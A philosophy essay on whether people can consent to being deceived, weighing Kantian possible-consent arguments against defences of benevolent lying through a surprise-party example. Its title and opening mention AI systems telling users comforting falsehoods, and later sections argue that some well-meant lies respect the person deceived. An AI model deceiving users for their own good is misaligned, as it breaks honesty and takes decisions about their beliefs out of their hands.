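# Consent to being deceived and the ethics of benevolent deception by AI

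## What are deception, consent and treating a person merely as a means?

Much of the writing in moral philosophy about consent to being deceived starts from Immanuel Kant. Some Kantian philosophers hold that nobody can give such consent, because a person who knows about a deception is no longer deceived by it. Everyday life seems full of counterexamples. The dispute bears on doctors who give placebos, psychologists who mislead volunteers and, more recently, AI systems that tell users kind or comforting things that are false.

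Suppose Priya's friends are planning a surprise party for her fortieth birthday. One of them, Daniel, tells her that he has booked a table for two on Saturday. She arrives expecting a quiet dinner and is delighted to find thirty people in the back room. But for a week, her friends have intentionally led her to believe something they knew to be false.

### Deceiving, lying and keeping quiet

Daniel deceived Priya, meaning that he intentionally caused her to have a false belief. Dougherty defines deception this way in *Deception and Consent*, so misleading someone by accident doesn't count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), many philosophers also count actively sustaining a false belief that the person would otherwise have lost. Dougherty excludes merely letting someone remain mistaken.

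Daniel's method was a lie, meaning a statement that the speaker puts forward as his own view but believes false. People can also deceive without lying. Suppose another friend, Ruth, tells Priya that she has to work on Saturday. This is true, since Ruth works until noon, but she says it so that Priya will think she is busy all day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying has a less innocent example. A man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex this week. She had a date with her ex the night before, but she answers, truthfully, that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Deception doesn't need words either. One of Kant's examples is packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

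Lies can also fail to deceive. If Priya had seen through the story about the table for two, Daniel would still have lied to her, but he would not have deceived her, because a lie deceives someone only if it succeeds. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this to be false. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied even though what he said is true.

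A third friend says nothing to Priya about Saturday. This is concealment, which keeps information from someone without causing a false belief. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. The distinction can be hard to draw in practice, since silence at the right moment may cause a false belief as effectively as a statement. But it matters here because agreeing not to be told something is much less puzzling than agreeing to be told something false.

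Some untrue statements are not deceptive. A servant who tells a visitor that "Madam is not at home" may be using a polite code that both understand to mean she does not want company. Actors and novelists say false things without meaning anyone to believe them. Philosophers disagree over whether a guilty man is lying if he denies everything in the face of overwhelming evidence and expects nobody to believe him. That disagreement matters little here, because nobody is deceived.

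Daniel's deception was benevolent, meaning that he intended it to benefit the person he deceived. If he also told Priya's manager that she had a dental appointment, so that she could leave early, that lie would be kind to Priya. It would not be benevolent deception, because he would be deceiving the manager for Priya's benefit.

A white lie is a small lie told to spare feelings or ease an encounter. In a case that linguists put to people in Ecuador, a woman asks her husband whether her new dress looks good on her, and he says yes although he finds it ugly and too tight. Some people would also use the term for telling a dying person whatever will let them die in peace. Hardly anyone would use it for a lie that hides a Jew from the Gestapo, even though that lie is right, because too much depends on it. So benevolent deception need not be a white lie. A doctor who hides a fatal diagnosis behind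 a false one may mean only good, but the lie is too serious to be a white lie.

### Consent as a power

Consent, in the sense that matters here, makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who consents. A patient's agreement, for example, makes a surgeon's incision treatment rather than assault. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, calls this permissive consent and says it releases other people from duties. Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, describes it as a normative power, an ability to change what others may do, often just by saying so. The word "consent" can also refer to agreements that create new obligations, such as promises, but those are not at issue when Priya's friends wonder whether they may lie to her.

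For consent to be valid, the person must usually be informed, free and competent. Being informed means understanding what the other party is going to do and why. Being free means at least that nobody has coerced her into agreeing. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* illustrates a lack of competence with a taxi driver who has been hypnotised into believing that he cannot refuse any request. He sets off for the airport without protest and seems to have agreed, but the hypnosis left him unable to give valid consent.

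Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to know in order to consent, and about whether consent is a state of mind or something she has to express. The second dispute matters for surprise parties, where friends tend to reason that the guest of honor loved her sister's party, so she must be happy with the idea of one for herself. They may be right, but philosophers dispute whether being happy with an idea amounts to giving permission.

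Consent also has limits. Fahmy, following the legal theorist Victor Tadros, distinguishes duties that another person's consent can release us from and duties that hold whatever the other person says. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, points out that Kant thought a liar violates a duty to himself. If Kant was right, Priya's permission could not cancel that duty. Her consent might still settle whether Daniel has wronged *her*, and the argument about consent depends on that question.

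### The formula of humanity and the false promise

The argument comes from a short passage in Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). It sets out what philosophers call the formula of humanity, which says we must use humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". By humanity, Kant means the capacity to set ends for oneself through rational choice. He holds that things have a price and can be replaced by something of equal value, while beings with this capacity have dignity, which has no equivalent.

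The word "merely" matters because people constantly use one another in harmless ways, as when a customer relies on a waiter for dinner and the waiter relies on the customer for a tip. To treat someone merely as a means is to use her in a way that fails to respect her capacity to choose. Kant holds that this is always wrong, but he does not think it is the only way to wrong someone. For example, a person can wrong someone by showing contempt for her without using her for anything.

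Philosophers disagree about what counts as using someone. *Treating Persons as Means*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one account on which I use you if I intentionally do something to or with you to reach a goal, and I intend your presence or participation to help bring that goal about. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a falling child does not use the spectator, who was just in the way. Daniel does seem to use Priya, since he cannot throw her a party unless she turns up. But some philosophers doubt that a doctor who treats a patient to save the patient's life is using him, and they could say the same of friends who lie to someone for her own pleasure. If they are right, Daniel is not using Priya, and so is not treating her merely as a means, whether or not she consented.

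In Kant's own example, the deception is selfish. A man who needs money borrows it by promising to repay, knowing that he never will. Earlier in the book, Kant condemns this by a different test. If everyone in difficulty made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the trick would stop working. He returns to the case under the formula of humanity, at pages 429 to 430 of the standard German edition. There he writes that the borrower sees at once that he wants to use the lender merely as a means, because the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him" and cannot "contain the end of this action" in himself.

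Kant therefore has two complaints about the borrower. The lender cannot agree to how he is being treated, and he does not share the borrower's purpose, since he thinks he is lending the money for a while and the borrower means to keep it. Kant adds that the conflict with his principle is even plainer in attacks on people's freedom and property, where the attacker ignores that his victims have purposes of their own. He does not explain why the lender's agreement is impossible rather than very unlikely.

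Later philosophers have given three accounts of the kind of agreement that matters. Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill defend the possible-consent reading, on which the person must be in a position to agree or refuse. In the party example, Priya would need a chance, on her way to the restaurant, to say yes or no to what Daniel was really doing. On the actual-consent reading, the person must in fact agree. Pauline Kleingeld's version, the best known of the recent ones, also requires the person doing the using to make it conditional, on principle, on that agreement. Priya might have said years ago that she would love a surprise party, and we would have to decide whether that remark amounted to agreeing to this lie. On the rational-consent reading, the person must be someone who would have sufficient reason to agree if she knew the facts. Parfit (2002) begins from the same passage, taking Kant to mean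 in part that we must never treat rational beings in ways to which they could not consent, and in later work he made the test one of rational consent. Whether Priya would have sufficient reason to go along with the plan, knowing about the lie and the thirty guests, may depend on how she feels about crowds, but it does not depend on whether anybody asked her.

All three readings assume that Kant was talking about consent, but the German leaves room for doubt. His verb is *einstimmen*, which translators usually render here as "agree". *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* examines twenty passages in which Kant uses the word or its relatives, and argues that "align" or "attune" would be more accurate. In most of those passages "consent" reads strangely or makes no sense, as when Kant writes of a person's opinion of his own worth lacking *Einstimmung* with the moral law. On this view, Kant's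 readers built the consent test out of his example. It might still be a good test, but its defenders couldn't rely on Kant's authority to justify it.

### Two questions about lies and consent

Most of what philosophers and lawyers have written about deception and consent concerns whether consent obtained by lying is valid, not whether someone can consent to being deceived. Dougherty opens with the real case of Ana Margarita Martinez, who married Juan Pablo Roque in Florida, believing he was a fellow Cuban dissident. He vanished, then appeared on television from Havana a few days later and revealed that he was a spy. She sued the Cuban government, arguing in part that the fraud meant she had never validly consented to sex with him. Cuba did not contest the suit, and the court awarded her millions of dollars.

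In a case like this, the victim is lied to first and then consents to something other than the lie. Martinez agreed to sex and to a marriage. A householder who lets in a man posing as a police officer agrees to a visit. To decide whether such consent counts, we can ask what honesty and disclosure the deceiver owed the victim, or what the victim had to know about the encounter to agree to it.

Whether a person can consent to being lied to is a separate question from whether a lie invalidates her consent to something else. Suppose scientists tell a research volunteer that a drug is safer than it is, and she signs the consent form. The doubt is whether her signature permits them to give her the drug. If they instead tell a volunteer that some of what she hears during the experiment will be false, and she signs, nobody has tricked her into signing, but it is still unclear whether her signature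 can permit the falsehoods.

Dougherty explicitly distinguishes whether deception is wrong in itself from whether it invalidates someone's consent, and says that either may be true without the other. Priya's evening raises two questions: whether her yes to a dinner for two was valid consent to a room with thirty people in it, and whether she could have given Daniel permission to tell her that the table was for two. The Kantian argument is about that permission. The difficulty is that if he had asked her for it on the Friday, she would have known about the party.

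## Why would it be impossible to consent to being deceived?

On Korsgaard's view, Daniel has difficulty asking Priya's permission because of the nature of deception itself, so a cleverer way of arranging the surprise party would not help. Her explanation of why Kant's lender "cannot possibly" agree to a false promise applies to every deception, whatever the motive.

### Korsgaard's argument

Her argument runs roughly as follows, with "assent" meaning the same as "agree".

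1. A person can assent to what someone is doing to her only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it.
2. A lie deceives her only while she does not know that it is a lie.
3. So while the lie is deceiving her, she lacks knowledge that she would need in order to assent to it.
4. If she finds out, the lie no longer deceives her, and whatever she then agrees to is something else.
5. So nobody can assent to a deceptive lie as it happens.
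6. An action that depends on the other person's being unable to assent to it treats her merely as a means.
7. So every lie that deceives someone treats her merely as a means.

The first step relies on the idea that people cannot assent to something when they have no chance to do so. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint knows what is happening but cannot stop it. Kant's lender could keep her money, but she doesn't know that the promise to repay her is false. Korsgaard regards coercion and deception as the most basic ways of wronging other people because assent requires both knowledge and the power to refuse, and each takes one of these away.

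Korsgaard means "cannot" literally. If the test were whether the victim would mind, the result would depend on her temperament and on luck. Suppose you steal something from me that I was about to give you as a present. We both wanted you to have it, and I may be too fond of you to be annoyed. According to Korsgaard, you have still used me merely as a means, so the test cannot be whether I mind.

The hardest case for the argument is a victim who knows everything and goes along with it. Suppose a man asks a friend for money and promises to repay it next week. She knows he has no intention of repaying it, but she gives him the money because she wants him to have it. She has the knowledge and power that Kant's lender at least partly lacked, and she shares the borrower's purpose, so if anyone could accept a false promise, she could.

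Korsgaard answers that even this friend does not accept a false promise. If she tells him to forget the nonsense about next week and just take the money, she is giving him a handout. If she says nothing and plays along, she is only pretending to accept his promise. Either way, her knowledge makes it a different transaction. Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, makes the same point about a loan of twenty dollars. I can agree to give you the money without letting on that I know you are lying, but if we try to arrange the deceit between us, "it ceases to be deceit".

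A person can knowingly agree to hear a lie, as the friend did when she let the man lie to her, but she can't also be deceived by it. The argument therefore applies to deception, and to lies only when they succeed. It applies equally to deception without words, such as Kant's packed bag, because Korsgaard's test condemns any action whose nature and effect depend on the other person's ignorance or powerlessness.

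### Why it makes no difference that she would have said yes

Korsgaard explains Kant's other complaint, that the lender does not share the borrower's purpose, in a similar way. She says the lender never had the chance to choose that purpose, so it doesn't matter whether the lender would have been happy for the borrower to keep the money.

This rests on Korsgaard's view that everyone who contributes to a project should get a vote on it, and that someone who needs another person's help must tell her the facts and ask. Daniel may be right that Priya would vote for the party, but he has predicted her vote instead of letting her cast it. On this view, a lie told for someone's own good also takes the decision away from her, however well the liar knows her.

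Korsgaard also says why getting people's help this way is so objectionable. The false promiser works out that the lender will decide to give him the money if he tells her she will have it back next week. He treats her reasoning as a means of getting the result he wants. Korsgaard argues that lying makes a tool of a person's reason, as physical coercion makes a tool of her body, and she thinks this is why lying so horrified Kant. Daniel uses Priya's reasoning in the same way, because he knows she will turn up at the restaurant on Saturday if she believes there is a table for two.

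The account covers much more than lies. Korsgaard says it also counts against tidying up an anecdote, or stressing one part of a story, to be sure of getting the reaction one wants. Many readers will take this as a sign that something is wrong with the account. If the same test condemns both a polished anecdote and a fraudulent loan, we can't learn much from it about how bad either is.

Korsgaard replies in part that the formula of humanity describes an ideal, which we may sometimes depart from. She borrows this distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls, who separated principles for a society in which everyone acts justly from principles for coping with one in which not everyone does. If a murderer comes to your door and asks where your friend is, you may lie to him, because otherwise he would be using your honesty for his own ends.

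But this concession does little to help well-meaning deceivers. Korsgaard allows departures from the ideal only in dealing with evil, and there is no evil to deal with at Priya's party. She discusses a philanthropist who goes door to door pretending to conduct a survey in order to find suitable people to give his money to. She calls his method "tricky and underhanded" despite his generous purpose. A householder who has seen through him would do best to tell him so.

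### O'Neill on the chance to refuse

Onora O'Neill had published a closely related argument a year earlier, in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985). She argues that people can genuinely consent only if they could have refused, and that deceiving or coercing them rules out their genuine consent because it rules out their dissent "in principle".

The chance to refuse must be real. Kahn discusses an objection from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, who imagines a murderer asking whether he may shoot you, hearing you say no, and shooting you anyway. Technically, he gave you a chance to dissent. O'Neill's version avoids this objection because she says that anyone who goes ahead after a refusal has removed any genuine possibility of refusing.

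Her account of deception relies on the idea of a maxim, the principle behind what a person does. The false promiser lets the lender see some of his smaller intentions, such as to borrow a certain sum today, in cash. These suggest an innocent maxim of borrowing money and paying it back, which the lender can agree to. She cannot agree to his real maxim, because his plan works only as long as he hides it. Victims of fraud often seem to have agreed to so much partly because they did agree to nearly every detail, but those details misled them about the plan.

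O'Neill and Korsgaard disagree about how much of a person's conduct has to pass the test. Korsgaard applies it to any action that depends on the other person's ignorance. O'Neill applies it only to fundamental maxims, the basic intentions that govern the rest of what someone does, because we could never give other people a chance to accept or reject every aspect of our plans. O'Neill therefore allows that a deceptive step may be permissible within a plan that is not fundamentally deceptive, as with jokes and surprises between friends.

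Her version is more believable as a guide to everyday life, but it needs a way to tell which intention is fundamental. Someone who makes a false promise could say that his fundamental intention is to feed his children and that the lie is a detail. Kahn, who defends O'Neill, admits that the approach may seem sophistical to some people, because we end up arguing about when a deception "really counts as a deception". Daniel's story about the restaurant is plainly a deception, so O'Neill's best defense of him would be that he deceived Priya without acting on a maxim of deception.

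She also doubts that any single list of conditions makes consent possible everywhere. For example, an agreement between a prostitute and a client may look free on both sides but not be free if a pimp controls the prostitute. So even when someone seems able to say no, we may have to look at her wider circumstances to decide whether she really could.

### How much the argument proves

People who say that nobody can consent to being deceived may have any of three claims in mind. From weakest to strongest, they are:

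- Nobody can give informed consent to a particular lie at the moment when it deceives her.
- Nobody can consent to being deceived at any time or under any description.
- Every deception treats the person deceived merely as a means.

The claim that a person cannot consent to a particular lie while believing it is very hard to deny. It needs only the first two steps of Korsgaard's argument, that assent requires knowledge and that deception requires ignorance. When Priya believes what she is told about the table for two, she cannot at that moment be consenting to it as a lie.

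To rule out consent at *any* time, Korsgaard would need the stronger premise that a person must have this knowledge and power when the act takes place. Consent in general doesn't require that. A patient under general anesthetic doesn't know what is going on and couldn't stop it, but the consent she gave that morning still counts. Korsgaard could reply that surgery, unlike deception, doesn't depend on the patient's ignorance, since an operation on an awake patient would still be an operation. That difference explains why someone can agree to surgery, but not to deception, while it is happening. It doesn't explain why agreement given earlier should lapse when the deception begins.

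To rule out consent under any *description*, Korsgaard would need to show that people must know the details of what they agree to. We don't usually require that either. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, points out that someone who agrees to a haircut permits countless different sequences of snips without having thought about any of them. Suppose Priya had once told her friends that they could lie to her about her birthdays whenever they liked. She would have known what kind of thing she was permitting, though not which sentences would be false. The argument so far gives no reason to think she would have known too little to consent. Korsgaard raises the possibility of prior agreement only in a footnote, where she mainly doubts that a person would go on trusting someone after making such an arrangement with them.

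The claim that every deception treats someone merely as a means needs further premises. One is that the deceiver is using the person, which is doubtful when he acts entirely for her benefit. Another is that possible consent is the right test. Someone who prefers the actual-consent or rational-consent reading can accept that Priya could not have consented that night and still deny that this shows Daniel treated her merely as a means.

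Someone's inability to agree to an act doesn't by itself show that the act treats them merely as a means. An unconscious accident victim cannot agree to emergency treatment, but the paramedics who save his life don't treat him merely as a means. Korsgaard can distinguish this case from Daniel's, because the paramedics' work does not depend on the victim being unconscious, while Daniel's plan depends on Priya's ignorance. But Korsgaard still has to show that depending on a person's ignorance always treats her merely as a means. That seems right about the false promiser, who gives the lender no say at any stage. It is much less clear when the person asked to be deceived, since she helped decide how others would influence her beliefs.

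The abstract of a talk by the philosopher Brian Haas, *Kan't Consent to Deception?* (2026), attributes to Kant the view that something inherent in deception and in consent makes it impossible to consent to deception. Haas argues that taking this view seriously teaches us something about deception, consent and Kantian ethics. Taken at face value, the view allows no exception for consent given in advance or in general terms. Kant's remarks about the false promise don't commit him to such a broad view, because the lender in that example hasn't given either kind of consent.

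### Lies that obtain consent to something else

If the argument has a gap, it concerns how much a person has to know to consent. Philosophers have discussed that question at length when writing about lies that get someone to agree to something other than the deception itself, usually sex.

Dougherty argues that it is seriously wrong to get someone into bed with a lie that conceals a deal-breaker, a fact that would have led the other person to refuse. This applies even to lies about one's job, hair color or romantic intentions, which many people consider only a minor wrong. In his example, Victoria wants to sleep only with someone who shares her love of peace and nature. Chloe tells her that she was in a war zone as a humanitarian, when she was there as a soldier. Dougherty holds that Victoria did not validly consent to sex with Chloe, and that sex without valid consent is always a serious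 wrong.

Dougherty supports this with a case in which Aisha asks to leave her dog in a friend's apartment. She knows that the friend loathes Chihuahuas, so she says that the dog is a Great Dane, and the friend hands over the key. When he comes home to a Chihuahua, Aisha can't defend herself by saying that he agreed to a dog. Dougherty explains such cases by the principle that the rights we waive are the rights we *intend* to waive. The friend intended to allow a Great Dane, so he did not give permission for the Chihuahua.

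The principle has some odd results, as Dougherty recognizes. Courtney lets Candace store antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney did not validly consent, and says that Candace is blameless because she had no way of knowing.

Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, think this principle has unacceptable implications. Almost anyone on a first date has something in their past that would put the other person off. If any such fact invalidates consent, a conscientious couple would have to spend at least an hour going through possible deal-breakers before having sex. The principle also seems to turn ordinary regret into a violation of rights, since people often discover afterward that an experience had a feature they would have refused. And it would let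 a person's later approval make her earlier consent valid, which few philosophers accept. Anyone who hoped to count Priya's delight at the party as her permission for the lie would face the same difficulty.

Bromwich and Millum nevertheless agree with Dougherty that lying about a deal-breaker invalidates consent. They think it does so because of what the deceiver does, not because of what the victim doesn't know. In one of their cases, Yadira collects fifty dollars from Dashawn, supposedly for child refugees, but plans to keep it. She knows he would refuse if he knew her plan, and by lying about it she takes control of a decision that was his to make. Candace knew no more about the skis than Courtney did, so she did not control Courtney's decision, and Courtney's consent was valid.

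Other critics defend the more lenient view that Dougherty attacks. Manson (2017), in *How not to think about deceptive sex*, argues that deception makes consent less voluntary by degrees, so only lies about strong deal-breakers invalidate it. He counts a deal-breaker as weak if the person would have overlooked it had things been only slightly different. Bromwich and Millum consider this irrelevant, because the liar controls the deceived person's actual decision however close that person was to not caring. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and Deception*, argues that deception need not seriously undermine consent, and that when sexual deception is seriously wrong, its effect on consent may not be the only reason.

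These positions all concern Victoria's consent to the sex, not whether she could have given Chloe permission to lie. Dougherty grants that people sometimes want to be deceived, as when someone would rather her partner lie than provoke a jealous reaction she does not endorse. If anything, his principle makes consent to deception easier to imagine. A person who can waive just the rights she intends to waive might intend to waive her right to the truth about certain things, provided she has such a right and can waive it.

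### What people think about consent and lies

Most people do not share the philosophers' view that deception about a deal-breaker invalidates consent. Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, gave American survey respondents short stories in which one person makes a condition clear, another lies about meeting it, and the first agrees as a result. In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men. Frank falsely tells her that he is not married, and she sleeps with him. Sommers asked 100 people whether Ellen gave consent to sleep with Frank, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The average answer was 77. About a third answered 100, and four people answered 0.

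Sommers found much the same pattern in other settings.

| What the person agreed to | What the lie was about | Respondents | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A police search without a warrant | What the police were looking for | 58 | 82 |
| Buying a house | Whether it had termites | 48 | 73 |
| Taking part in research | The purpose of the study | 51 | 73 |
| Elective ankle surgery | Whether insurance would cover it | 97 | 67 |
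| Sex with a man who had HIV and passed it on | Whether he had HIV | 52 | 49 |

The average rating for the HIV case doesn't show how sharply respondents disagreed. Their ratings varied much more than they did for Ellen and Frank. Even in this case, 60 percent said that what happened was not rape, and some explained that the lie was a terrible wrong of a different kind.

The respondents still disapproved of Frank's lie, rating the wrongness of his behavior at 85 out of 100 and his likeability at 13. In other studies, Sommers found that people largely agree that coercion and incapacity invalidate consent. She also found that their judgments resemble an old legal distinction between lies about the nature of an activity and lies about a side issue that induces a person to take part.

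These results don't refute Korsgaard's first step, although Ellen's case may seem to show that consent requires little knowledge. Sommers was studying what people think consent is, and she says herself that surveys don't tell us what is morally right. Even if her respondents are correct that Ellen consented, Ellen knew she was agreeing to sex and didn't know that Frank was married. In consent to deception, the deception is itself the thing to be agreed to, so a person who knows nothing about it has nothing to agree to. Sommers's respondents could consistently say that Ellen consented to the sex but not to the lie. Their high ratings for the wrongness of what Frank did suggest that few of them thought she had given him permission to lie.

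## Does a surprise party show that deceiving someone can respect them?

Hardly anyone would say that Priya's friends wronged her. Yet they lied to her for a week and gave her no chance to refuse, which on Korsgaard's account is enough to treat her merely as a means. Kahn takes the surprise party example from the philosopher Barbara Herman and presents it as an instance of the common complaint that Kant's ethics forbids things that seem innocent.

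The party is a harder case for Korsgaard than the lie to the murderer at the door. Priya has done nothing to forfeit the truth, and she can decide for herself how to spend a Saturday evening. There is also no emergency, so if her friends did nothing wrong, it can't be because honesty would have led to something terrible.

### Strudler's condition for a respectful lie

In *Respectful Lying*, Strudler (2016) uses surprise parties and negotiation to argue that a lie to an innocent and generally competent person can respect her autonomy. He calls the possible-consent test unworkable. In his view, a lie can be respectful when the truth would undermine the person's choices and the lie gets her what she would reasonably think she has most reason to choose. The second condition resembles the rational-consent test, and Parfit likewise denies that deception by its nature rules out consent.

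Priya's party seems to meet both halves. Suppose that for her fortieth birthday she would most like to walk into a room full of friends she was not expecting. Korsgaard would have Daniel tell her the facts and ask for her vote. But asking would rule out the surprise she would have voted for, leaving her to choose between a party she knows about and some other plan.

Korsgaard could answer that respecting someone's autonomy means letting her decide, which is different from getting her what she would have chosen. An assistant who orders exactly the lunch you would have ordered has still chosen for you. The objection is fair in that case, because the assistant could have asked without spoiling the lunch. But when asking would spoil the thing itself, as with a surprise party, acting on a good guess about what someone wants may be as close as anyone can come to letting her decide. Strudler would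 count this as respecting her, though Korsgaard would not.

The first half of Strudler's condition keeps it from permitting every well-meant lie. Suppose Priya's friend, a doctor, wants her to stop smoking and falsely tells her that a scan shows a shadow on her lung. Priya may agree that she has most reason to stop. But she could also stop smoking if she knew the truth about the scan, so honesty would not take that option away from her.

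The second half matters more when the truth really would deprive someone of something she values. A husband who hides a brief affair might say that his wife can have her contented marriage only if she doesn't know. Some wives would rather not know and others would be appalled at the idea, so he would have to know a great deal about her before he could claim to be respecting her. He also has an obvious interest in concluding that she would rather not know. Daniel has a stronger claim to be respecting Priya, since plenty of people like surprise parties and he gains little by thinking that she is one of them.

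### Lies in bargaining

Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, defends lies about a person's reservation price, the worst price that person would accept. In his example, he needed a taxi in Madrid to move about ten boxes from a hotel to an apartment. He knew they would fit because a taxi had brought them from the airport. The driver acted shocked and said there were far too many to carry. Strudler offered to pay extra, but the driver shook his head, so Strudler paid the fare on the meter and gave up. When the driver complained that there was no reasoning with him, Strudler realized that the man had been bargaining.

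Strudler sees no reason to think the driver did anything wrong. Each side in a negotiation needs some idea of the other's limit, but whoever reveals his limit first gives the other a chance to take advantage of him. Exaggerated claims let the truth come out gradually. For example, Strudler might have proposed two trips, and the driver might then have found a way to do the job in one for a higher price.

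This is only a loose parallel to Priya's party. The driver may have hoped to mislead Strudler about his price, but he expected Strudler to see through the claim about the boxes, which was rather like "Madam is not at home" in that respect. Daniel, by contrast, needs Priya to believe him. The driver's lie also got neither man what he wanted, since Strudler ended up renting a car.

Strudler has a more useful explanation of why people may have no complaint when others lie to them, which is that they can consent to it. His example is a parlor game called *Liar, Liar*, whose players score points by getting one another to believe false things about their lives. Anyone who joins the game agrees to that. But he sees no reason to think that people in business negotiations have agreed to anything similar. He points out that if you ask for a ride from a man who sometimes drives drunk, you have not consented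 to his being drunk.

He argues instead that negotiators *assume the risk* of lies about reservation prices. He says a person assumes a risk if she knowingly and voluntarily exposes herself to it and it is fair for her to bear it. His character Puritanical Paolo joins a poker game after announcing that he does not consent to lies. The other players may still lie to him, because he knew how the game was played and it would be unfair to make them change it for him. Fairness can also be a reason to deny that someone assumed a risk. Courts have refused to hold that a factory worker assumed the risk of injury by disabling a safety device when the manufacturer should have made the device harder to disable.

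Strudler makes exceptions for naive negotiators, who don't realize what they are exposing themselves to, and for lies about material facts, which can leave a buyer with something other than what she thought she was buying. Sherwood (2025), in *An unreasonable assumption*, rejects his defense, including the appeal to assumption of risk and the claim that the lies he defends are useful signals.

Priya may have assumed a similar risk. If she has helped to surprise other people, and told a few lies to get them to their parties, she can hardly complain when her friends do the same to her. But unlike the poker players, who choose to play, Priya didn't choose to turn forty. If Priya has said, like Paolo, that she doesn't want to be deceived, her friends could take her out to dinner instead, whereas the poker players could accommodate Paolo only by spoiling their game. It would be unfair to make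 her put up with a surprise party because other people enjoy them.

### Do the surprises of friendship count as deceptions?

O'Neill writes that the jokes and surprises in which friends express their friendship "do not count as deceptions". Daniel's fundamental maxim is presumably something like giving his friends a good time on their birthdays. Priya can agree to that, and she could have said so the day before without spoiling the surprise. O'Neill adds that similar jokes and surprises might amount to fraud, serious disrespect or unacceptable paternalism if the person behind them were acting on a different maxim.

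Daniel plainly deceived Priya, so O'Neill does better to base her case on his maxim. But deceivers can easily find worthy maxims. A doctor who hides a fatal diagnosis can say his fundamental maxim is to spare his patients distress, and many patients would agree to that maxim too. O'Neill could call some of these doctors unacceptably paternalistic, but we can't tell which ones by asking whether patients could agree to the maxim.

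According to students' notes of his lectures on ethics, Kant made an exception for joking lies, which he said are not immoral "if they are not taken to be true". This exception doesn't cover Daniel's story, because Priya takes it to be true. Korsgaard explains that false stories told as jokes are harmless because their purpose is to amuse, which does not depend on deceiving anyone. The surprise at Priya's party, however, depends on deceiving her.

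Another remark in the same lecture, which Kahn also quotes, suits Daniel better. Kant compares the white lie to pretending to be tipsy, an untruth that breaches no obligation and so is "properly no lie". But he doesn't explain there how to tell which untruths breach an obligation, and that is what is in dispute about the party.

### The party in an ideal world

In Korsgaard's ideal world, which Kant calls the Kingdom of Ends, people can never use deception. She quotes a lecture in which Kant says that if everyone meant well, nobody would lie, because lying would be pointless. Surprise parties suggest otherwise, because people who all meant well and wanted to delight a friend would still have a reason to tell her that she was going to a dinner for two.

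Daniel can't use her exception for dealing with evil, and she ranks respect above benevolence, so his kindness doesn't excuse the deception either. She thinks it is appropriate to regret departing from the ideal, even when doing so is clearly right. That is plausible when someone lies to save a life, since we would rather live in a world where nobody had to, but Daniel doesn't seem to have anything to regret.

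His lie does better on the universal law test, which Korsgaard considers less strict than the formula of humanity. A method passes if it would still work when everyone used it. If everybody got a surprise party every year, a story about a quiet dinner would fool nobody. But friends who save surprise parties for the occasional big birthday can be open about this policy, because the guest of honor still doesn't know that hers is one of the occasions. Korsgaard reasons similarly that a lie can fool the murderer even if everyone would tell it to him, because he thinks nobody knows he is a murderer. On her view, though, passing this test would not be enough to justify Daniel's lie, because the stricter test still applies among friends.

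She could accept that Priya's friends fall a little short of an ideal. The philosopher John Shand takes a similar view of practical jokes in Daily Philosophy's *Kant's Joke*. In one of his examples, you open a friend's exam results, announce a fail, and then reveal that it was a pass. Many people would not want to do this even if the relief outweighed the shock, and Shand thinks Kant can explain why. While the joke lasts, you have put your will in place of your friend's, and at best you are guessing that your friend would approve.

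But the exam joke also briefly makes your friend miserable about something that matters a great deal. That could explain the discomfort without appealing to Kant. If Shand were right about the cause, people who dislike practical jokes should feel much the same about surprise parties, and probably few do.

### Pallikkathayil's objection and Kahn's defense

Pallikkathayil also objects more broadly that the possible-consent reading rules out every act that depends on force, coercion or deception, including some that are plainly permissible. Kant himself allows people to use force to defend themselves and to make others join a state, and he allows states to use force to enforce laws and punish criminals. Fahmy agrees that the reading rules out too much. Under it, a police officer who arrests a suspect would be treating him merely as a means, because the suspect can't stop the arrest by withholding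 his consent.

Kahn replies on O'Neill's behalf that people who use force in these ways need not have a fundamental maxim of force. He adds that a working legal system may be one of the conditions that make consent possible. He replies on Korsgaard's behalf by appealing to her distinction between ideal and non-ideal conditions.

Pallikkathayil therefore also looks for a counterexample to Korsgaard's test that would hold even in an ideal world. Suppose you look out of your window to see whether people in the street are wearing coats, and one of them signals to you to stop. Surely you may go on looking. Kahn answers that Korsgaard's test would at most require you to stop looking at that person, and that an ideal person would presumably not mind. He insists that any counterexample to an ideal principle must be possible in an ideal world.

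Priya's party could happen in an ideal world, so it is a better counterexample than the window. Kahn's answer about the window doesn't apply to the party. An ideal Priya might not mind the lie, but Korsgaard insists that it doesn't matter whether the person minds.

Kleingeld argues in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* that Korsgaard's test is also too lenient in some cases. Suppose a surgeon kills a healthy man and uses his organs to save five other people. An extremely altruistic man could agree to this without changing what the surgeon does. So on Korsgaard's test, the surgeon does not use the man merely as a means, even if the man never agreed.

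Korsgaard might reply that a surgeon who overpowers his victim depends on the victim's powerlessness. But then the verdict depends on how we describe the act. The victim could agree to the surgeon taking his organs, but not to the surgeon taking them by force. Similarly, Priya could agree to her friends giving her a party, but not, at the time, to them surprising her with one. Korsgaard needs a way to choose between these descriptions, and O'Neill's appeal to fundamental maxims is one attempt to provide it.

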